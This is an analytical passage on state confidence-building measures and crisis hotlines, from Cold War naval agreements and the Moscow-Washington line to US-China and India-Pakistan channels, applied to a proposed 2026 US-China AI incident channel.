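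In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes, in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), explain why trustworthy states would be more willing. Both kinds of state lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state gains from exploiting others, so it gives up more by cooperating. In Kydd's model the states meet twice, and the first meeting works best when its stakes are moderate. If the stakes are trivial, a hostile state will cooperate so that it can exploit its rival at the second meeting. If they are too high, even a trustworthy state will not take the risk. Kydd concluded that states that want only security can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other.

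Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The software assigned each player a benign or hostile set of payoffs and told players only the odds that their partner was benign. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second. Benign pairs cooperated most often after moderate first-round stakes, as Kydd had predicted. Benign players made under 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign.

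The players still cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the initial chance of a benign partner was only one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar differ from national security officials, but the experiment was designed to favour cooperation, and officials who have spent their careers watching a rival may be harder to persuade. Kydd seems right about which gestures carry information but too optimistic about how much they can achieve when trust is low.

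By this standard, the US-China agreements of September 2026 are weak evidence of either government's intentions, because a government that planned to race would sign them as readily as one that did not. The incident channel could become more informative with use, because a deceitful government would prefer to hide its embarrassing accidents than report them.

### Four families of measures

Armed forces have used confidence-building measures for decades, and most of the proposals for AI adapt an older one.

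| Family | Military example | AI version | What a cheat would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Data on forces and where they are | Published doctrine, testing practices, reports of incidents | Little, unless the rival can check |
| Prior notification | Notice of large exercises | Notice of large training runs or deployments | Surprise |
| Observation | Foreign officers at exercises | Outsiders at tests, joint attempts to make a model fail | The ability to hide |
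| Rules of conduct | Safe distances between warships | Marking of autonomous systems, limits on how they behave near a rival's forces | Freedom to harass |

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made an early case for confidence-building measures for AI in *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* (2021). Two years later, OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on such measures with people from companies, government and universities. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues report the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), including incident sharing, joint testing, exercises and hotlines. They adopt Horowitz and Kahn's point that these measures can start small and grow into formal rules. This gradual approach suits a technology whose abilities often become clear only after training.

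Rivals can learn from published doctrine what a government has ordered its own forces to do. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, for example, sets out who must approve weapons with autonomous functions. A company can similarly publish a system card, which describes a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to misuse it, and which outsiders can read without access to the model. But Shoker and colleagues concede that outsiders struggle to verify these documents, and that an adversary may have reason to exaggerate or understate its models' abilities.

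Military system cards would also have to cover the people who use the system. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system at first identified the plane as military and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had judged correctly that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement and did not pass on his view. An outside government that knew only Aegis's accuracy would have missed most of what went wrong.

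Incident reports deal with this kind of failure after it happens. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021, mainly for systems at sea and in the air, so that states could tell whether a system had malfunctioned or followed orders. Participants in the Berkeley workshop could not agree on what should count as an incident or why a state would report one accurately.

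Marking autonomous systems might prevent some incidents. A drone boat could use a light or a radio signal to show that nobody is on board, so an approaching captain would know not to expect a human reaction to a warning. But an enemy could also use the signal to identify boats it could sink without killing anyone, so a navy might use it in peacetime and switch it off in a crisis, when misunderstanding is most dangerous.

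*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes notice of large training runs in a proposal for arms control. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A much less ambitious, confidence-building version would keep the notice and drop the ban, so that each government would know when its rival was conducting a large training run. Without some monitoring of chips, though, each would have to take the other's notices on trust.

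Proposals from 2026 are mostly about accidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that participants in a US-China dialogue want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or starts a cyber operation. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before this happens. The best-known Cold War naval agreement depended on a similar habit.

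### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews harassed each other with low passes, mock attacks and deliberate bumping. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while passing near the carrier Essex, killing the bomber's whole crew. The US government proposed talks that year, and the Soviet government accepted in 1970. Officers from the two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two short rounds. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

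Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out the rules of the U.S.–Soviet agreement. Ships had to keep clear of each other, and a ship on surveillance had to stay far enough away not to endanger the one it was watching. Crews could not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or shine lights at a rival's bridge. Both sides had to announce dangerous activities in advance. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either navy. It also excluded encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on it, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

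The two navies also met every year to review their complaints. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how Vice Admiral John Weinel prepared the American delegation for the first review in 1973. He told them to take no interest in Soviet secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. If the Americans had seemed to be collecting intelligence, the Soviet officers would have had a reason to say less.

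Pedrozo repeats an estimate that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. But the incident figures are rough. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's history of the subject, Bogart mentions over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet or Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At 40 a year, the total would have reached 300 in under eight years, so the two counts must use different definitions.

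The cause of the fall is also hard to know. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, find three reasons why the two governments wanted an agreement: fear that an incident would escalate, surveillance operations that had become more alike, and a general improvement in relations. Any of these might have made captains more careful without a treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Winkler traced the incidents partly to the Vietnam War, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973, as the number of incidents was falling. The historian Yuan Zhang thinks that both governments cared more about their strategic aims, and that the agreement only changed the form of their confrontation.

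The Soviet response to complaints is better evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. An American admiral found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the next review. This account comes from American officers' recollections. Relations between the two countries were at their worst in years, so détente cannot explain the change in Soviet behavior.

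The reviews also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that in April 1980 Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of committing six violations against the USS Harlan County in eight days. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that a delay might let Moscow claim the agreement had lapsed. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

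Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought the Soviet officers valued the agreement because it gave their navy a direct relationship with the US Navy that the other Soviet services lacked. If he was right, the people who gave the orders at sea would have lost something they valued by breaking it. Few people in either government have a comparable stake in the US-China AI dialogue, which trade negotiators handle.

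The agreement did not stop a government that wanted to send a message. In April 2016 Russian jets passed within about 30 feet of the American destroyer Donald Cook, according to Stars and Stripes (2016), and two months later the two countries reaffirmed the agreement in Naples. In Redden and Saunders's view, the rules covering similar US-China incidents were adequate, but China harassed American surveillance ships off its coast to pressure the United States into ending their missions, an aim that a more detailed rule would not have changed.

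### Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna

On land, the European states began with limited commitments and expanded them over fifteen years. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional. In the Soviet Union the rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the western border. A state acting in bad faith could comply while giving up almost nothing. In 1981 Moscow announced a large exercise without giving details such as the number of troops.

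The Stockholm Document of 1986 was more demanding and extended the area covered to the Urals. States had to give 42 days' notice of military activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers to those involving at least 17,000 troops. Each state also had to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. Such an inspection is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a government preparing a surprise attack could hardly let foreign officers drive around its assembly areas.

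Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power the year before the agreement and was already changing Soviet policy. The agreement probably did more to reveal this change than to cause it, so the inspections alone may not explain the trust that followed.

The Vienna Document, which the states first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and weapons. It lowered the threshold for giving notice of military activities to 9,000 troops and the threshold for inviting observers to 13,000. A state worried about another state's unusual military activity could ask for an explanation, and that state had 48 hours to reply.

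Russia learned to work around these rules. The rules exempt exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved, and Russia held many of these. In 2017, Russia and Belarus declared that 12,700 troops would take part in an exercise, just under the threshold for observers, though Western governments suspected the true number was much higher. Russia also refused to negotiate an updated version of the document that would have closed some gaps.

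In January 2022, Russia began moving troops into Belarus for an exercise that it said was below the limits. In February, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces around its borders. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed and did not attend the meeting Ukraine then called. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

The measures were meant to give warning, and their designers knew they could not stop a government that had decided on war. Russia's refusal to reply was in one sense a warning, because a government with nothing to hide would have had good reason to reply. But Russia had also refused to explain a build-up in April 2021, and no invasion had followed. As in the worked example, a refusal is informative only if honest states rarely refuse. Russia had ignored the rules so often that its neighbours could learn little from one more refusal, and several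 European governments doubted until the last days that it would attack.

### Why AI is harder to observe

Inspectors can count tanks, but much of what matters in AI is software, which a government can copy, hide or change overnight. A drone, for example, looks the same before and after an update that lets it choose its own targets.

Chips are easier to count than models. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They would keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. They also want limits on research, enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power. Shoker and colleagues also see limits to hardware controls, which they think will probably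 not prevent misuse when anyone can adapt an open model.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests looking at organisations. Armed forces gain an advantage from AI when they build it into their training, doctrine and routines, which takes years, so an agreement doesn't have to keep up with every new model. This answers the complaint about pace fairly well for a missile force or a fleet, whose exercises a rival can watch, but is less convincing for cyber operations, where a small unit could start using a new model within days.

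Private companies also hold much of the information. Shoker and colleagues warn that officials may struggle to give assurances if they do not know what companies in their own country can do. Similarly, Pedrozo opposed a US-China version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement partly because it would bind only the two navies. In 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable. An AI agreement between governments could also fail to cover companies.

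Perry World House sees an advantage in the companies' role. Because these technologies are developed commercially, the standards and testing practices behind them are already partly public, and diplomats can refer to them more easily than to a secret programme. Companies can also take some measures without waiting for their governments, such as publishing system cards. The advantage is smallest when a military has adapted a commercial model for its own use, because the published tests describe a different system.

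The most serious difficulty is that disclosure can expose weaknesses. A test report might show that a targeting system fails in heavy rain or mistakes a certain kind of truck for a missile launcher. The report would be strong evidence of careful testing, but an enemy could use it to time attacks for heavy rain or to use those trucks as decoys. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. With software, there can be very little room between the two, because the details that would prove a system safe may also be the ones an attacker needs.

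The burden is also uneven. During the later Cold War, Moscow proposed notice of naval exercises and limits on them, which Washington generally opposed because its fleet was central to its strategy. In AI, the leading country has more to give away by describing its methods, while a country that is behind may fear that inspectors would find out how far behind it is. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on chips will eventually show what kind of work the chips are doing, but inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

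### Measures that reveal little

Some measures avoid most of this trade-off by describing procedures rather than systems. Shoker and colleagues suggest that governments publish how they test and approve military AI, or the minimum performance they require. A government could reveal even less by naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or by listing which capabilities need extra approval. Governments and companies could also share safety tests built on public but hard-to-find information, since knowing how to make a model refuse dangerous requests does not necessarily help anyone build a more powerful one.

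Exercises with invented weapons, like the one in Thailand, don't require much disclosure either. In 2022 more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre. But those countries were on friendly terms, and Shoker and colleagues warn that even simulations are difficult to organise where trust is low.

Accepting these measures is weak evidence of a government's intentions if they reveal almost nothing, because a government that plans to cheat loses little by accepting them. It could publish an excellent approval procedure and ignore it. This is a serious flaw when the promise is to slow down, because each side gains by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

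Accidents are different because neither government benefits when one is mistaken for an attack. If a software fault sends an American drone towards a Chinese ship, Washington wants the ship's captain to believe the truth, and the captain wants to know it. Their interests align, like those of the job applicant and the employer in Farrell and Rabin's first example. Talk alone may then be enough, provided that neither side has used false accidents as a cover before. An approval procedure that Beijing has already read would make an American explanation easier to follow, and a named official would give Chinese officers someone to ask.

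The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly says that talks can at best keep AI from starting crises and help leaders stop a slide into conflict. It considers military AI the most tractable subject because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Persuading either government to delay an AI model would take measures closer to the inspections of 1986, and neither has offered any.

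## How crisis hotlines work and why they fail

Governments set up crisis channels to send urgent messages faster than normal diplomacy allows, so that one side can explain an accident before the other retaliates. The line that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963 is the best documented, because the United States has released the messages sent over it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

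### The path of a message

Before leaders can explain an incident over a hotline, they have to find out what happened. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a secret memo written two years before the line opened, warned that leaders often could not explain at once what their own forces were doing and could offer only general assurances. But it said the other side would probably believe a warning about a single runaway missile or bomber, because nobody would plan to start a war with one weapon and then announce it.

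Someone then has to decide whether to send a message. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) points out that the 1963 agreement did not oblige either government to use the line. In September 1983, when Soviet warning systems falsely reported incoming American missiles, the Soviet military did not use it to ask whether the United States had launched any. The CIA had foreseen that bluffing could also cause silence. Governments often bluff in a crisis, and a leader who wants to keep a rival guessing will not welcome a request for clarification.

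The receiver needs to know that a message is genuine. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government made the coded tapes that encrypted its own messages, and its embassy delivered matching tapes to the terminal in the other capital. A message that decoded into readable text had almost certainly come from the right machine, but the tapes could not show who was with the operator. In 1967 the Soviet side asked more than once when President Lyndon Johnson would be at the American end, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which records the memories of Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow.

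The original cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Accidents cut the cable several times. A Finnish farmer once dug it up with a bulldozer, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*.

Each government writes in its own language and the receiver translates. On 10 June 1967 a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and arrived four minutes later. A translator had a first English version ready at 9:00 and President Johnson had it at 9:05, according to notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Two days earlier, a first translation was ready forty minutes after the message left Moscow, according to the times in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

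Small courtesies can go wrong too. Johnson's first message began "Comrade Kosygin" because American operators had asked the Moscow operators how to address Kosygin properly. Soviet officials wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

The message must also reach someone with the authority to act. The main American terminal is in the Pentagon, where six teams of two work eight-hour shifts, according to Electrospaces (2012). The White House had no terminal when the first Soviet message of the 1967 war arrived, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a quick connection from the Pentagon.

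How quickly a government replies depends on how it makes decisions. Johnson answered Kosygin's message of 10 June less than half an hour after seeing it. Kosygin had taken more than eight hours to answer one of Johnson's messages that week, probably because the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, decided collectively what to send.

### Why the line carried text

The designers of the Moscow-Washington hotline chose teleprinters, and the line never included the red telephone of popular films. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), they did so because a phone call could have raised the risk of war through a hasty decision, an angry outburst, a clumsy phrase or a mistranslation. Engineers in the early 1960s would also have struggled to encrypt speech securely without revealing secret technology.

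A written message lets advisers read the same words, argue about them and check the translation, whereas an interpreter on a live call has one chance to get it right. When Kosygin threatened on 10 June to take steps "including military", Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure the phrase was there, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*.

Washington and Moscow have had a separate voice link since 1990. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held the first video call over their bilateral link in December 2021, eleven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

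### Cuba and the line of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent a settlement offer of about 3,000 words. The Americans needed about twelve hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it, and they had barely prepared an answer when a harsher letter arrived the next morning. Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

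Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, argues that the Cuban missile crisis made a direct line between Washington and Moscow politically possible. The strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had proposed one in 1958. In 1962 Moscow had offered better communications only as part of a larger disarmament programme, but in April 1963 it accepted the line without the rest of the programme. The two governments signed the agreement in June, and the line opened on 30 August.

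### The war of June 1967

The line carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day the war began, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged twenty messages in six days. Their governments supported opposite sides, and both had naval forces in the Mediterranean.

Neither leader had used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, although Egypt had evicted UN troops from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran. Simon and Simon think Soviet officials drafted even Kosygin's opening message in advance, perhaps to buy time for the Arab states. The message proposed nothing specific and mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had been at war for hours. This evidence is circumstantial, and a slow bureaucracy could also have produced an out-of-date message.

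On 6 June, Kosygin used the hotline to call for a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, and Johnson replied that morning in favour of a resolution containing both. Before Kosygin answered, the Soviet ambassador to the UN agreed in New York to a ceasefire alone. Thompson recalled that the United States would probably have accepted the withdrawal clause as well, so the Soviet Union may have settled for less than it could have obtained.

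The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty. Johnson was sending aircraft to the scene, and he used the line to tell Kosygin why, since Soviet officers might have thought the aircraft were joining the war against Egypt. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson thought this was exactly the right use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

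Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria within hours. Johnson sent a calm reply but also turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. CIA director Richard Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would notice and report the change of course. The leaders exchanged several more messages over about three hours, and the tension eased as Israel accepted a ceasefire.

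Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. Kosygin's message did, but he could have delivered his threat through an embassy, and Johnson's news that Israel was about to stop fighting would then probably have reached him later. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed Americans. Israel also had less reason to fight on by 10 June because it had captured the Golan Heights.

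Later leaders used the line to apply pressure as well as to reassure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send his toughest message in office, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Leaders rarely use the hotline, so Washington and Moscow created a channel for officials to use more often. They agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the link between them opened in April 1988. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. Staff work around the clock, exchanging the notifications that arms control agreements require. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan later joined the link, and in 2013 the United States and Russia also made the centers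 responsible for a cybersecurity link.

Advance notice of a missile launch can reduce the risk that the other side mistakes it for a nuclear attack. In November 2024 Russia fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Moscow had warned Washington about thirty minutes beforehand through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice. Russia gave this notice even though it had suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the year before.

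The notice probably survived such bad relations because sending it was routine. Officials under standing instructions do not have to ask a president whether a message will look like weakness. Both militaries also had an obvious interest in preventing a mistaken alarm, so the case is weaker evidence about messages that would embarrass the sender.

### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998, according to War on the Rocks. On 1 April 2001, an American reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for eleven days. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that President George W. Bush tried twelve times to reach Jiang Zemin. A US embassy official called it "the day of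 phone calls not returned", according to Pacific Forum (2022).

The US ambassador waited twelve hours just to meet Chinese diplomats. A hotline had existed for three years, but nobody answered it. The American Foreign Policy Council criticises US officials for deciding afterwards that they needed quicker and more reliable lines.

American defence officials spent years seeking a military hotline. The International Herald Tribune's *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little* argued before the agreement that a hotline would not change how differently the two defence establishments respond to emergencies. Under the defence telephone link the two sides agreed on in 2008, one capital requests a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to The Independent. Officials may speak immediately if both want to.

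During the confrontation over the surveillance ship Impeccable in March 2009, American and Chinese military officials took about 24 hours to speak. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune (2023) that Chinese officers answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings but were very reluctant to use the line for anything substantive. In 2015 the two militaries added video calls and a procedure for notifying each other of a crisis. The procedure, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, calls for secure conversations at the right level within an agreed time. Pacific Forum found no sign that they used the line in 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone.

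On 4 February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. China had already cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore these contacts. The countries' top generals spoke that December, and regional commanders held a video call in September 2024.

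Washington has also dropped channels. The first Trump administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment. CBS News reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, in addition to creating the AI incident channel.

### Why calls go unanswered

Pacific Forum blames hotline failures on China's centralised system, in which senior officers may not speak to a foreign military in a crisis until the party's civilian leaders have approved what they will say. A faster phone line does not speed up that approval. This explains the long silences of 2001 and 2009 fairly well, but not 2023, when Beijing made a decision and announced it.

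The Chinese Defence Ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that the United States had attacked a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue between the militaries. That May, the Foreign Ministry gave a similar reason for refusing a meeting between Austin and the new defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions. It wanted Washington to first correct its mistakes and show sincerity. In this view, respect has to come before communication, while American officials tend to put communication first because they think it matters most when relations are bad.

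Chinese officials also reject the idea that better communication would make American patrols near their coast safe. Li told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, had said in March that no number of guardrails could prevent a derailment if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path.

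Economists would call part of this worry moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. If a hotline makes a collision less likely to start a war, the US Navy may feel freer to patrol close to China. Nobody has good figures for any of this, but suppose that patrols cause ten accidents in a decade and that one in ten would escalate without a hotline, which gives one expected escalation. If a hotline cuts the chance to one in 25, patrols would have to cause more than 25 accidents in a decade before the hotline increased the danger of war.

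Even so, China would have to accept the extra patrols, which it considers a harm in themselves. But the United States has long run patrols for its own reasons, so they probably depend little on whether a Chinese officer will answer the telephone. Taylor and Bean suspect that Washington and Moscow also worried about weakening deterrence, and that this is partly why their 1963 agreement did not require them to use their hotline.

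Beijing may also use the channel as leverage. If Washington values military talks more than Beijing does, Beijing can punish it by cancelling them, at little loss to itself, and later offer to restore them at a summit. The events of 2022 and 2023 fit this account best, because China cancelled the talks in an announced list of countermeasures and restored them through an agreement between the presidents. Moral hazard explains the balloon case less well, since the encounter took place over the United States. A state can also seek leverage by using a channel often. The CIA memo predicted that Khrushchev might call every time an American aircraft flew near the Soviet Union, in order to restrict such flights.

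### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have one hotline between their foreign ministries and another between their directors-general of military operations. The military offices normally speak every week. On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Four days of air strikes, drone attacks and shelling followed.

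The Indian director-general, Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had contacted his Pakistani counterpart to explain the strikes, and that Pakistan had brusquely turned him down and warned of a severe response. On 10 May the Pakistani director-general called him at 3:35 pm Indian time, and the two agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 pm. Each government accused the other of violations that night, but the truce held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

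The same hotline was therefore of little use while Pakistan intended to retaliate, but very useful once both governments wanted to stop. Accounts differ on what changed their minds. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and claimed credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled the matter directly. American pressure may have led them to stop, but the officers still needed a quick way to agree on exact terms and a time.

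### Habits, authority and equipment

| Line | Ordinary traffic | Who handles a message | Record in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline | Daily tests | Terminal staff, for delivery to the leader | Reassurance and threats in 1967 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Required notifications | Duty officials | Launch notice in 2024 |
| US-China defence telephone link | Tests, greetings, routine calls | Officials who need political approval | No quick answer in 2009; call declined in 2023 |
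| India-Pakistan military line | Weekly calls | Heads of military operations | Rebuff, then a ceasefire, in May 2025 |

Routine traffic seems to help, but it is not enough. The US-China link carries regular traffic and still failed when Washington most wanted an answer. North and South Korea have used their line for daily business, but Miller notes that it goes dead in periods of tension. The content of the traffic may matter more than its frequency. Exchanging holiday greetings does not prepare either side to report an accident, whereas the Indian and Pakistani officers regularly discussed firing across their frontier.

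The authority of the people on the line better distinguishes the hotlines that worked from those that failed. Ghai and his counterpart could pass an order to their forces within an hour or so. The Politburo was in session throughout the 1967 war, so Kosygin could speak for the whole leadership in his messages. A Chinese officer who cannot speak without approval can neither pass on an order that quickly nor speak for the leadership. The Chinese government could let that officer respond by approving a few messages in advance, such as an acknowledgement that it has received a report and is looking into it.

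There is less evidence on exercises. Daily tests show that the equipment works and that an operator is awake, but they do not rehearse the decision to call a leader at night. The durability of the equipment has mattered little in the known failures. The calls to Beijing failed because nobody chose to take them. Durability would matter much more in a nuclear war. The strategist Desmond Ball warned in 1991 that the Washington-Moscow line was not built to survive one, although leaders would need it to end the fighting.

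Four hotlines are too few to establish any of this firmly. Governments do not have to disclose when they use a hotline, so successes and failures may both be missing from the public record. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rivals that want to avoid war are more likely to keep up routine calls. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have come to value hotlines more for prestige than for use in a crisis. If so, many hotlines that look like failures were never meant to be used much in a crisis.

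Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from US-China maritime safety talks. They find that such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. The maritime talks began in 1998, which supports this finding, but Beijing cancelled them in 2022 along with other contacts.

### CATALINK

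The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, wants to change both habits and equipment. Kelly and colleagues at the institute recommend that officials make a habit of talking, so that they would already know each other's names and procedures in an emergency.

The Institute for Security and Technology houses CATALINK, a proposed hotline for all nuclear-armed states. Existing lines mostly connect two governments, but the institute's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) argues that an escalating conflict would probably involve more than two nuclear powers. A leader would type a short message on a simple device called the Puck. A component called the Broker would route it through a permanently active mesh network, which could use several kinds of channel in case some had failed. The message should arrive within minutes. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) calls the design principle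 "radical simplicity", meaning as few components as possible.

CATALINK's designers would publish the technology so that each government could look for hidden weaknesses. Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem in 1963 by buying cipher machines from a Norwegian manufacturer that both regarded as neutral. Another argument for encrypted text is the newer danger, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, that AI-generated audio and video could undermine trust in a leader's voice or face.

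CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines. The Swiss and German foreign ministries have promised support through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The system could make sending and authenticating messages much more reliable, particularly if war had damaged normal networks. It would have done little to help Bush in 2001 or Austin in 2023, because both could reach the Chinese government but could not get it to talk.

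## What an AI incident channel has to settle

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has almost no published terms. At the New York talks on 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that he presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that Beijing did not say then whether it accepted. The White House announced the agreement five days after the proposal and Beijing confirmed it the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

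On 10 November Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later the United States and China were still developing it, according to the same outlet's *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

| Term | What is public in December 2026 |
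|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompt warning of AI incidents |
| Incidents covered | "National security events" (September); serious incidents involving the sender's own models (November) |
| Exact threshold | Nothing |
| Staff and host agency | Nothing |
| Duty to reply or act | Nothing |
| Military systems | Nothing |

The two American descriptions do not cover the same events. If a criminal group in a third country adapted an openly released Chinese model to attack a hospital, the attack might well be a national security event, but officials in Beijing could reasonably deny that the adapted model still counted as Chinese.

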